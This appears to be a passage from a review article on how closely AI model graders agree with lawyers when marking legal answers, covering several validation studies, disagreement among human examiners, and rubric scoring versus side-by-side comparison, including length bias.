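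The examiners noted errors that GPT-4o missed. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue and discussed a problem that was not in the case. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. Karp and colleagues report that the more polished papers made a good first impression even on the examiners.

Three papers and one grader cannot support a conclusion as general as the study's title. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the result gives little evidence of how a current model would handle the same papers. But the marks were so far off that sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

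### A mixed result on Chinese appeals

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, asked AI systems to draft Chinese appeal judgments. A system receives the first court's judgment and any new facts, and has to decide whether to affirm or reverse. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores the draft from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Four legal experts scored a random sample of 50 cases for comparison:

| Dimension | Spearman correlation with the experts |
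|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.770 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.710 |
| Application of the law | 0.630 |
| Facts | 0.453 |

The team describes these correlations as strong, but 50 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.86 for the verdict and 0.20 to 0.65 for the facts.

The verdict score probably does best because part of it is mechanical. A draft automatically gets 0 if it affirms when the real court reversed, or vice versa. Even the best system predicted only 67% of outcomes correctly, so many drafts get 0 under this rule. To score the facts, the grader has to notice whether a long draft has left out new evidence, and such omissions are easier to miss.

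Kappa was only 0.452 on the prediction of reversal itself. If the two outcomes were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 73% of cases. The team calls this "substantial agreement", although researchers usually call values between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate. The team doesn't report how well the four experts agreed on the scores, so these results can't be compared with the level of agreement between humans.

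### A grader that was too strict

The errors can also go the other way. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 real questions about Korean fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official answers. One is whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area, which can decide whether a floor needs extra fire equipment. GPT-4o scored each system's answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the official one.

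To check the grader, people re-marked a set of answers that GPT-4o itself had written:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers (kappa = 0.74). But GPT-4o failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and passed only 3% of those they rejected. Measured accuracy was therefore lower with GPT-4o's grades (62.1%) than with the human grades (72.0%).

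Most of the wrongful fails occurred because GPT-4o tended to penalise answers that gave more detail than the agency's official answers, which were often short. The few wrongful passes were typically generic answers that left out something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who work at a graduate school of data science. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88) and argued that the task required no legal expertise because they had the official answer and the statutes. They may be right, but the test shows only whether GPT-4o compares two texts as careful readers do. A fire-safety lawyer might have found mistakes in answers that both GPT-4o and the authors accepted.

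### Why the results differ

The studies use different statistics, so nobody should rank them by the size of the number. A kappa of 0.60 is not worse than a correlation of 0.70. The more useful comparison is between the human agreement in each study and what the grader had to decide:

| Study | What the grader had to decide | Human graders and sample | Model and humans | Humans with each other | Direction of error |
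|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Does the answer meet this criterion? | Two experts, 101 tasks in law and finance | κ 0.54 to 0.61 | κ 0.59 | Unknown |
| Lee and colleagues (LEGIT) | Does it cover this issue and reach the court's conclusion? | Two groups of lawyers, 44 cases | α 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini | α 0.87 | Lenient |
| Enguehard and colleagues (LeMAJ) | Is each point correct and relevant, and is anything missing? | Lawyers, Robin AI's questions and 170 LegalBench answers | r 0.26 to 0.70 | 77% agreement on correctness, 53% on relevance | Unknown |
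| Karp and colleagues (Polish exam) | How good are the law, facts, logic and style? | Official examiners, three papers | 85 to 90 points against 8 to 37 | One joint mark | Lenient |
| Yang and colleagues (AppellateGen) | How good are the verdict, facts, law and reasoning, from 0 to 5? | Four legal experts, 50 cases | ρ 0.45 to 0.77 | Not given | Unknown |
| Chae and colleagues (fire safety) | Is it correct and complete compared with the official answer? | Two of the authors | κ 0.74 | κ 0.88 | Strict |

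Narrow criteria are the best-supported explanation. PRBench broke each task into small factual checks and came close to expert agreement, while the Polish exam used a single 30-point criterion for the use of legal provisions and got the worst result. But narrow criteria aren't enough on their own. LEGIT also graded issue by issue, and its graders were still much too lenient because they had to decide whether the answer's legal concept was the same as the court's. PRBench's criteria are self-contained, so they leave less for the grader to decide.

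Lee and colleagues tested narrow criteria more directly by having the same models grade the same answers with a single score from 0 to 10. Although the models were given the full court judgment, they agreed with one another less than when they graded by issue. This shows that narrow criteria make model graders more consistent, but not that the criteria bring their grades closer to those of lawyers.

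*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 850 practical questions on Chinese law, includes an example of a detailed rubric changing a grade. A couple had divorced on paper to qualify for buying a home, and the question was who owned some lottery winnings. Without the rubric, a grader gave one answer 76.5 out of 80. With it, the score fell to 49 because the answer had left out a required statute and part of the reasoning. This is a single example from a team promoting its rubrics, but anyone can check the omissions.

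**Reference answers.** A reference answer should help a grader with limited knowledge of the law. Enguehard and colleagues cite research by Michael Krumdick and others in which model graders did much worse without good references. But GPT-4o had expert material to compare answers with in both the Polish and Korean studies, and it was far too lenient in the Polish study and too strict in the Korean one. Its instructions in the Korean study were to check whether an answer was comprehensive "relative to the gold answer", which may have led it to treat any difference as a fault. The instructions for using a reference seem to matter as much as having one.

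Which corrections make sense also depends on whether the grader is too lenient or too harsh. LEXam's rule of taking the lowest of three marks is a sensible precaution against lenient graders like those in LEGIT, but it would make scores even less accurate with a harsh grader like the one in the fire-safety study.

**The age of the grading model.** Every grader in the table is out of date by December 2026, so the error rates describe older systems. Comparisons within studies don't show that newer models consistently grade better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the newest of PRBench's three graders and agreed least with the experts. In LEGIT, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well as the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74 against 0.69), while GPT-4.1 did worse than its own mini version. Very small models were clearly worse, with alphas of 0.11 to 0.20. A grader evidently needs a certain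 level of ability, but above that level, a stronger model may simply be more likely to give credit for doubtful answers.

**Language and jurisdiction.** No study in the table graded the same task in several languages, so the effect of language is largely untested. Language alone can't explain the grading errors, because the grader was too lenient in one of the two Korean studies and too strict in the other. Training on the local language didn't ensure good grading either. The two EXAONE models, from the Korean company LG, had the lowest alphas in LEGIT, although they were also among the smallest models. In Poland, GPT-4o came closest to the examiners on language and style and did worst on Polish procurement law. This fits a lack of local legal knowledge better than trouble with the language, but three papers are too few to establish the cause.

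The human graders treated as experts ranged from data scientists to examiners who help decide who joins an official tribunal. Their tasks varied just as much. The fire-safety raters compared an answer with an official text, and the LEGIT lawyers looked for issues that a court had already identified. Raters within each of these two groups agreed closely, as expected when much of the legal work has been done in advance. The Polish examiners had to find a decision's faults themselves, including ones no marking scheme would list, such as a judgment dated before the appeal. The model grader did worst on this task, which is much closer than the other two to how a supervising lawyer reads a draft.

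## When lawyers disagree about the right grade

Most of the validation studies above treat the expert marks as correct. That is reasonable if two experts would give nearly the same mark, but with legal essays they often wouldn't.

Hufeld, in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), asked 23 people to mark student answers to a practice exam in German administrative law. Each of the 15 answers went to 15 or 16 graders, for 230 marks in total. The graders had the facts and a suggested solution but no instructions on how to mark. On the German scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. One answer's marks ranged from 4, the lowest pass, to 14. Four answers had a failing average mark, yet 27 of the 61 marks for them were passes.

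Hufeld also reports that only 42% of marks were within one point of the answer's average. This estimate assumes that marks follow a bell curve with the average standard deviation, 1.85 points. Counting the 230 marks in the study's results table gives 47%. Hufeld's own definition of an acceptable mark is looser (within one point of the average rounded to a whole number), but 40% of the marks still fall outside it.

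Some graders were stricter than others. Two who marked the same ten answers gave average marks of 8.4 and 4.7. Strictness explains only part of the disagreement, because one grader gave the lowest mark for one answer and the joint-highest for another. Hufeld warns against applying the results to the German state exams, since they come from a single beginners' exam and first-time graders could take part.

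Disagreement like this limits how well any model grader can do in a validation study. Even a model grader that always gave the average mark of a huge panel of lawyers would have a correlation with single lawyers' marks of only about the square root of the intraclass correlation (ICC). Hufeld's three groups of graders had ICCs of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.86, with wide margins of error, so the highest correlations to expect are about 0.71, 0.79 and 0.93. A correlation of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best possible in one study and mediocre in another.

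This calculation assumes that lawyers' marks vary randomly around a correct mark. If they do, averaging marks from more lawyers brings the target closer to that mark. But lawyers may also split into groups that follow different rules, and then the average can be a mark that none of them would give.

### Three examiners and 26 models on the Thai bar exam

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a split. They gave a mock Thai bar exam, with three essay questions on partnership and company law, to 42 people preparing for the real exam and eight AI models. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from AI. The team then picked five candidates and had all three examiners and a panel of 26 AI models mark their 15 answers. Every grader worked from the same question, reference answer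 and grading regulation, and none saw another's marks.

The regulation, which the Thai Bar Council uses for its real exams, combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Conclusion matches the reference answer | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

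It does not define "acceptable" or "good" reasoning, so examiners rely on their training and experience.

For a closer comparison with the three examiners, the team chose three of the models in advance: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. These are the Krippendorff's alphas within each group:

| Answers | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership question (5) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
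| Shareholder meeting question (5) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Those two questions together (10) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Company director question (5) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All answers (15) | 0.36 | 0.77 |

On the partnership and shareholder questions together, the examiners agreed with one another as well as the models did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say this is because the regulation and the reference answer determined the mark. On the director question, the examiners' alpha was negative, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. Three of the five director answers caused most of this disagreement. Without those three, alpha over the remaining 12 answers is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

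### The answer that left out a section

The director question is about a company that sells electrical goods. Its shareholders replaced the directors on 26 February, and the company registered the change two days later. On 1 March, before the official gazette had published the change, two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Part (a) asks whether the seller can claim the price from the company. In part (b), a separate case, the new directors buy refrigerators and the company refuses delivery because the gazette has not published their appointment.

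According to the reference answer, both sellers win. In (a), Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for outsiders acting in good faith, and nothing suggests that this seller knew the directors had left. In (b), publication only gives notice, so the new directors already had authority. Each part is worth five points.

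One candidate reached the right conclusion on both. On (a), the candidate argued that the law protected the seller because outsiders could not be taken to know of an unpublished change and buying refrigerators was within the company's purpose. The answer never mentioned Section 1023/1.

Examiner A gave it 1 out of 10, commenting that it omitted "the decisive provision". Examiner B gave it 7 and considered the section "implicit but not named". Examiner C gave it 8. The three models noticed the omission too, but called the reasoning acceptable and gave 5.5 or 6. The marks for the other two contested answers followed a similar pattern:

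| | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer described above | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second contested answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third contested answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

None of the 26 models consistently marked like A, whose average on these three answers was 1.33. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest with an average of 2.33, but it gave the answer described above 5.5. Three other models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and 22 averaged 5 or more. The team counts these 22 as agreeing with B and C, which is a little generous, since only 16 of them averaged within the 6 to 8 range that B and C used.

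Some of the 22 also reached the same result in a different way. GPT-5.4 Mini, the main grader in *BenGER*, gave the three answers 8, 8 and 7.5. It consistently wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then rated it "good" because the conclusion was right. Across all 15 answers, the correlation between its marks and B's was −0.21.

Models with better legal ability did not grade more like A. Eight of the model graders had also taken the exam, scoring from 8 to 20 out of 30, and none of them marked the contested answers as A did.

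### Why picking the best-matching grader favours the majority

Benchmark teams often choose the model grader that agrees best with a panel of experts. Shi and colleagues, for example, had three legal experts grade a sample of answers for PLawBench, compared three models' scores with the experts' scores, and chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview because its scores correlated most strongly with the experts'. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that this method favours the majority whenever experts disagree.

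The arithmetic supports them. The examiners' average for the answer described above is 5.33. A model grader that agreed with A and gave 1 would miss the average by 4.33 points, while one that agreed with B and gave 7 would miss it by 1.67. Anyone who picks the grader closer to the average will therefore reject the one that marks like A. But selection can't explain the Thai result, because nobody had chosen those 26 models for their agreement with B and C.

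On this answer, the alternative annotator test would also favour a compromise that no examiner had endorsed. A model that gave 5.5, almost exactly the average mark, would beat all three examiners, although none of them gave anything between 1 and 7. When B is left out, for instance, the remaining marks are 1 and 8, and 5.5 is closer to that pair than B's 7 is.

High agreement among models doesn't show that they are right either. B and C thought one answer to the partnership question reached the wrong conclusion about who owed the money. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all treated the conclusion as correct. Yet Claude and Gemini gave the answer 4 points, as B did, because the regulation's point ranges for right and wrong conclusions overlap. This counts as a perfect match in the agreement statistics.

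Some of the models' agreement came from the material they shared. When the team withheld the reference answer, alpha among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Grading systems with different designs can also differ in strictness. The University of Passau's *Statistiken KI Korrektur* compares the marks of three AI grading systems with those of human markers, using 140 comparisons for each system. On average, one system was about half a point stricter than the humans and another was 0.8 points more lenient. The 26 models in the Thai study might have agreed less if each had used its own instructions.

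### How much can three answers show?

All three contested answers respond to the same question, and A is the dissenter each time, so the study observed one disagreement three times. Using 26 model graders doesn't fix this, because they all marked the same answers. On another question, the models' grades might match the stricter examiner's, or they might be split. The 95% interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the team says the exact values would change in a repeat study.

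It is also doubtful that A's marks reflect a legitimate reading of the regulation, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues assume they do. Under the regulation, examiners are to mark each issue separately. The candidate correctly answered part (b), which was worth half the points and doesn't depend on the missing section. A didn't object to part (b) in the comment on the answer, yet gave the whole answer 1 out of 10.

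A objected to the second contested answer for a different reason, saying that the candidate had ignored the distinction between registering the change and publishing it. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the candidate had cited this distinction, so at least one of them had misread the answer.

The first answer raises a similar puzzle. The only section number in its published English translation is Section 66, on a company's purpose, but A and all three models describe the answer as relying on Section 1023. Either the translation omitted a citation or all four graders reported one that wasn't in the answer.

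Some evidence favours A. On the 12 uncontested answers, A gave an average of 5.50, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C, so A was not an unusually harsh marker in general. The reference answer to part (a) is also based directly on Section 1023/1. But B wrote that reference answer and evidently thought a candidate could do well without naming the section.

### Mistakes, vague rubrics and real disagreement

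How a benchmark should treat a split depends on its cause. A mark is a mistake if the grader would withdraw it after rereading the answer. If A overlooked part (b), the mark of 1 is a mistake, and a model grader should not be expected to reproduce it.

If the regulation is too vague, each examiner has to invent a rule for answers with missing sections. The Bar Council could settle this in one sentence, for example by capping such answers at 6, without changing Thai company law. Hufeld suggests that the spread in German grades comes partly from an unclear marking standard and partly from the lack of a clear idea of what legal ability is.

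Other disagreements would remain even after a second reading and with a clearer rule. One lawyer might want the memo to argue that the café's supplier accepted e-mail as notice by replying to it, while another might think that argument too weak to put in front of a client. Both have read the memo correctly and understand the rubric, but they have different views of what good advice is, and a model grader that agrees with either of them isn't wrong.

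The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to show the graders one another's reasons and let them revise their marks. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners align their standards beforehand, because benchmarks that rely on a single expert also skip this step. That was a fair choice for measuring disagreement, but the examiners did not discuss their marks afterwards, so nobody knows whether A would have changed the mark.

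### What to do with marks of 1, 7 and 8

Averaging the grades works well when the differences are random. With the standard deviation of 1.85 points from Hufeld's study, the average of three independent graders would typically be off by about 1.1 points, and the average of 16 by less than half a point. Averaging works badly for the Thai answer, where it gives 5.33, a grade that reflects nobody's view. Under Bavaria's rules for the state exam, two examiners' marks are averaged if they differ by no more than two points, but another examiner is brought in if the gap is three or more. Benchmark designers could likewise send widely split marks back for review before using them to test a model.

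**A stricter rubric is the right response to vagueness.** Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) describe how to write one in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*. They needed guidelines for judging whether passages from a case file support a finding by the European Court of Human Rights. Four legal experts labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They did this for three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions, defining more precisely what "supports" means as they went.

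A stricter rubric can also hide a real disagreement. A rule that caps answers without Section 1023/1 at 2 points would make every careful grader agree with A, and a rule that deducts one point would make them agree with B and C. Agreement would rise equally under either rule, so the increase can't show which is better. Whoever writes the rubric chooses between them, and the benchmark's developers should report who made that choice and why.

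One option is to keep all the marks. *BenGER* treats grading as a distribution of plausible expert marks. In the Thai case, the published result would be "1, 7, 8", so readers could see that the answer was contested. A model grader would then need to be tested on whether it recognises both the view that the missing section is decisive and the view that it is a minor fault. Running the same model repeatedly is unlikely to produce both views, since Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical marks when the Thai team ran it three times on the same answers (alpha 0.998). It might work better to assign each view to a separate grader and report both scores. The main drawback is the cost of the human marks. Three are enough to reveal some splits, but not to show how common each view is among lawyers.

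Guha's *LegalBench2* starts from the view that legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. Several attorneys compare pairs of responses on tasks ranging from litigation to civil legal aid. One aim is to produce a separate leaderboard for each attorney, based on that attorney's preferences. An AI system that reasons well but leaves out section numbers might rank near the top of B's leaderboard and near the bottom of A's. A law firm could then use the leaderboard of the attorney whose standards are closest to its own.

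This suits real differences in professional judgement better than an average does, but it needs many comparisons from every attorney. A personal leaderboard also preserves that person's mistakes along with their standards. If A forgot about part (b), a model grader trained to predict A's choices might learn to ignore correct work. How consistently attorneys judge may also depend on whether they score answers or compare them, which JudgmentBench tests.

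## Checklists or side-by-side comparison

A model grader and a lawyer who mark with the same rubric can agree perfectly and still miss what makes the work good. The project page for Guha's new benchmark, LegalBench V2, gives an example in which two AI systems summarise a court ruling for a litigator, and both get the holding right. One puts it after two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out the limits the court set on its reasoning. The other opens with the holding and points out the fact that narrows the ruling's value as precedent. Both pass a criterion such as "states the holding", but a litigator comparing them side by side would probably choose the second at once. A better rubric would also cover the limits, if its author thought of them in advance.

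The case for side-by-side comparison goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on a scale. Lawyers may also recognise a persuasive argument or a good strategy without being able to list what makes it so. The case for rubrics is that they make graders check each point and record what they found. Few researchers had tested both methods on the same professional work before JudgmentBench.

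### Answers of known quality

Such a test needs a measure of quality that is independent of both methods. If the measure is lawyers' preferences or rubric scores, the method that uses it wins automatically. Court outcomes would not work either, because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.

Yang and colleagues therefore created answers that were meant to differ in quality. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks that Harvey wrote with former lawyers from large firms. One task is to redraft an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to answer the arguments in a summary judgment brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The researchers prompted it to aim for the same level on six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning,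 judgement and nuance).

A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4 then compared answers in pairs and preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 cases, and good to intermediate in 67. Other ways of creating the levels gave up to 90% agreement, but the team wanted to avoid trivial comparisons. Checking the levels this way reintroduces a little of the circularity, because pairwise comparison favours differences that show up side by side.

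For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The two methods alternated from task to task, and nobody used both on the same task. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices:

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
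| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate (single judgements that favour the higher level) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the win rate counts how often the higher-level answer got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

### How 67% becomes 0.908

Side-by-side comparison looks nearly perfect in the first row and only moderately good in the second, although both rows describe the same judgements. The win rate counts each judgement separately. The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels and compares it with the intended ranking.

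Pooling makes a large difference. The 1,530 choices cover three pairs of levels on each of 30 tasks, which gives 90 cases with 17 choices each. If 17 lawyers each have an independent 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, it is right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to this, with comparison putting the higher level ahead in 82 of the 90 cases (91%) and rubric averages doing so in 51 (57%).

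With only three levels, the correlation also changes in large steps. A task scores 1 if the whole order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed.

In a talk in June 2026, Yang pointed out that lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would also push the correlation towards 1 if there were enough of them. Their majority would need almost 7,000 independent choices per pair to be right 95% of the time. The 0.908 correlation is therefore relevant to a benchmark that pools many judgements. A partner who asks one colleague which of two drafts is better should expect the colleague to be right closer to 67% of the time.

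Adding more lawyers would not necessarily make rubric scoring more accurate. The average scores would become more precise, but if the criteria give an intermediate answer as many points as an excellent one, the averages will still rank the answers incorrectly.

The most experienced lawyers, those with 20 or more years in practice, had the weakest results. They chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for lawyers with four to seven years. Yang suggested in the talk that this pattern came from sample sizes, which affect the rank correlation. But the win rate shows the same pattern, and it doesn't depend on sample size in that way. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the result could be chance. It could also mean that the "excellent" answers weren't much better in the ways senior lawyers care about.

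### Eight model graders

All eight model graders the team tested had higher win rates with side-by-side comparison than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's win rate was 60% with comparison and 43% with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 89% with comparison and 47% with rubrics.

GPT-5.4's rubric result is worse than chance, mainly because of deductions. Harvey's rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), so the excellent answers ended up with slightly lower totals. Without the deductions, it would have ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 25 of the 30 tasks instead of 11. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

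GPT-5.4's ordering of the levels correlated only weakly with the lawyers' ordering, which is a separate measure from whether it found the intended order. The average correlation was 0.375 with comparison and 0.200 with rubrics. The rubric figure is hard to interpret because the lawyers' own rubric orderings may be largely noise.

The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the lawyers, with 0.611 and 0.242. Its choices were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count and number of headings. The prediction score was 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with the lawyers may therefore come from both favoring the same surface features.

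### Quality or length?

Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended answer far more often than the lawyers did, but always picking the longer answer would have been more accurate than Claude and all the lawyers, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

To see how much this mattered, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. Each comparison reused the excellent answer from a pair the lawyer had already judged but replaced the lower-level answer with a new, longer one. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,600 words and the intermediate one 800, Claude wrote a new intermediate memo of about 2,400 words. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, but they won only 43.7% against the longer answers.

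Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- Before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about 66% of the advantage over chance is associated with length. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changes only the answer's length.

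The second assumption is doubtful, because an intermediate memo three times its original length may well cover more law. Length can be part of quality in legal work, so the 66% does not measure bias. But the lawyers preferred the longer answer about as often when the difference in length was small as when it was large, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a response to the extra analysis. The team also acknowledges that comparison may be faster partly because lawyers took such shortcuts.

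Under the model, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long, only 2.8 points above the 54.2% for rubrics. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up used fewer lawyers and only pairs that included an excellent answer. Nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics, so it is unclear how much of comparison's lead would remain if the answers were equally long.

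### Bad rubrics or a bad method?

The rubrics did poorly largely because the lawyers gave answers from different levels the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons between the two, and fewer in 10.5%.

Total scores varied widely, so the criteria weren't too easy, but they seem to have measured something narrower than the six qualities in the prompt. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of those matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics also varied greatly in detail. One had 26 criteria, while another had two, which is very few for separating three levels of quality.

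So the study shows that comparison beat these particular rubrics, which Harvey's experts wrote for a benchmark and a different group of lawyers applied. After the talk, Yang agreed that a full answer would require testing the best possible rubrics. The lawyers who applied the rubrics agreed only moderately (0.442) on the few answers that more than one of them scored. The side-by-side choices weren't very consistent either. Two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, though they nearly always saw different versions of the answers.

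Nagl calls side-by-side comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality. One of Nagl's objections is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect. For example, a well-reasoned memo might leave out clause 14 while a plainer one covers it.

The team partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. When GPT-5.4 compared 1,500 pairs of these answers side by side, it chose the one with the higher average level 58% of the time, compared with 45% with rubrics. This gap was similar to the earlier one, but no lawyer judged these answers, and the differences between them still came from prompts.

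Evidence from real answers is less favourable to comparison. Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four US law exams. When GPT-5 used the professor's rubric, its scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93. Pairwise comparison with the same rubric did no better. But if the professors graded with their rubrics, this test favours rubrics, much as using preferences as the standard would favour comparison.

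### What a preference leaves out

Comparison also has a practical drawback because the result comes without reasons. A lawyer can dispute the café memo's mark on clause 14, but has nothing specific to check if the memo simply loses to another. Nagl considers rubric grading the easiest kind to audit, because people can inspect the standard, how the grader applied it and the final decision. This matters most in exams, where candidates may be entitled to reasons for their grade.

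A preference also depends on what the memo is compared with. The same café memo could win against weak competitors this year and lose to better ones next year, while its rubric score would stay at 75%.

Whether comparison saves time depends on how many systems are in the test. Three answers need either three scores or three comparisons, and comparison is faster because each one takes less time than a score. Ten answers need ten scores, or 45 comparisons if graders compare every pair. At the median times in JudgmentBench, that is about 47 minutes for rubrics and 86 for comparison. The two methods take about the same time with six answers. Benchmark designers can reduce the number of comparisons by sampling pairs. The rubric total excludes the time spent writing the rubric.

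Comparison by lawyers is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard if the answers are of similar length. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs a rubric, or at least written reasons. Graders can combine the two methods by comparing answers criterion by criterion and explaining each choice. Nagl notes that nobody has tested a version of this that compares each answer with a fixed reference. Yang's group is trying to derive rubrics from lawyers' preferences.

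### Law professors who preferred AI answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used side-by-side comparison to evaluate AI against human experts. Julian Nyarko of Stanford is the senior author of both this study and JudgmentBench. Sixteen US contract law professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the team selected 40. One was whether someone who offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

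Each professor answered ten of their colleagues' questions. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the professors' casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time picking which of two answers they would rather give a student. Some pairs contained two AI answers. When the pair contained one AI answer and one professor's answer, they picked the AI answer 75% of the time.

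Every professor chose the AI answers over their colleagues' at least 56% of the time. The best professor's answers won about half of their comparisons with the AI systems' answers, while the worst professor's won 3%.

The headline of Stanford Law School's public announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, is broader than the experiment supports. The professors had about three minutes per answer and were asked to avoid research. Those conditions are realistic for office hours, but they don't show what the professors could write with more time. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and nobody measured whether students learned more from the AI answers.

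The professors were also told to go with their overall judgement of accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, rather than on correctness alone, so a clear answer with a small legal mistake could beat an accurate but clumsy one. Length was again the strongest predictor of which answer won, even though the team had told the AI systems to match the length of typical professors' answers. Length and other surface features explained only part of the AI systems' lead, so content probably mattered too.

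Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they preferred Gemini. Gemini won 76% of its comparisons with professors, so two judges who each independently chose it that often would agree 63% of the time. Actual agreement was about 65% on hypothetical cases and on questions of doctrine, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the policy figure is clearly above 63%. The study compares agreement with a minimum lower than 63%, which makes the evidence for a shared standard look stronger.

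A forced choice always produces a winner, even when both answers are bad, so the study also let professors flag any answer that would harm a student's learning. They flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the AI answers on average. These rates are better evidence for the AI systems than the 75% figure because they concern each answer on its own. Thomson Reuters similarly has attorneys judge whether work is fit for professional use, which can't be determined from a win or a rubric score.

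The team wanted to rank newer AI systems without taking more of the professors' time, so it tested Llama-4 Maverick as a grader. On 754 pairs of answers, Maverick matched the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. But when a pair set an AI answer against a professor's, a grader that always chose the AI answer would also have done well, because most of the professors' votes favored the AI. Maverick then judged 42,652 more pairs and ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. The professors had never seen answers from most of those systems. Salinas and colleagues are reasonably confident in the overall pattern but less confident in the exact order of closely ranked systems.

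## Biases in model grading

Lawyers who compared answers side by side tended to choose the longer one, and model graders have similar biases. How much a bias matters for a benchmark depends largely on whether it affects every system equally. A grader that is more generous to some systems than to others can change their ranking, whereas equal generosity only raises the scores.

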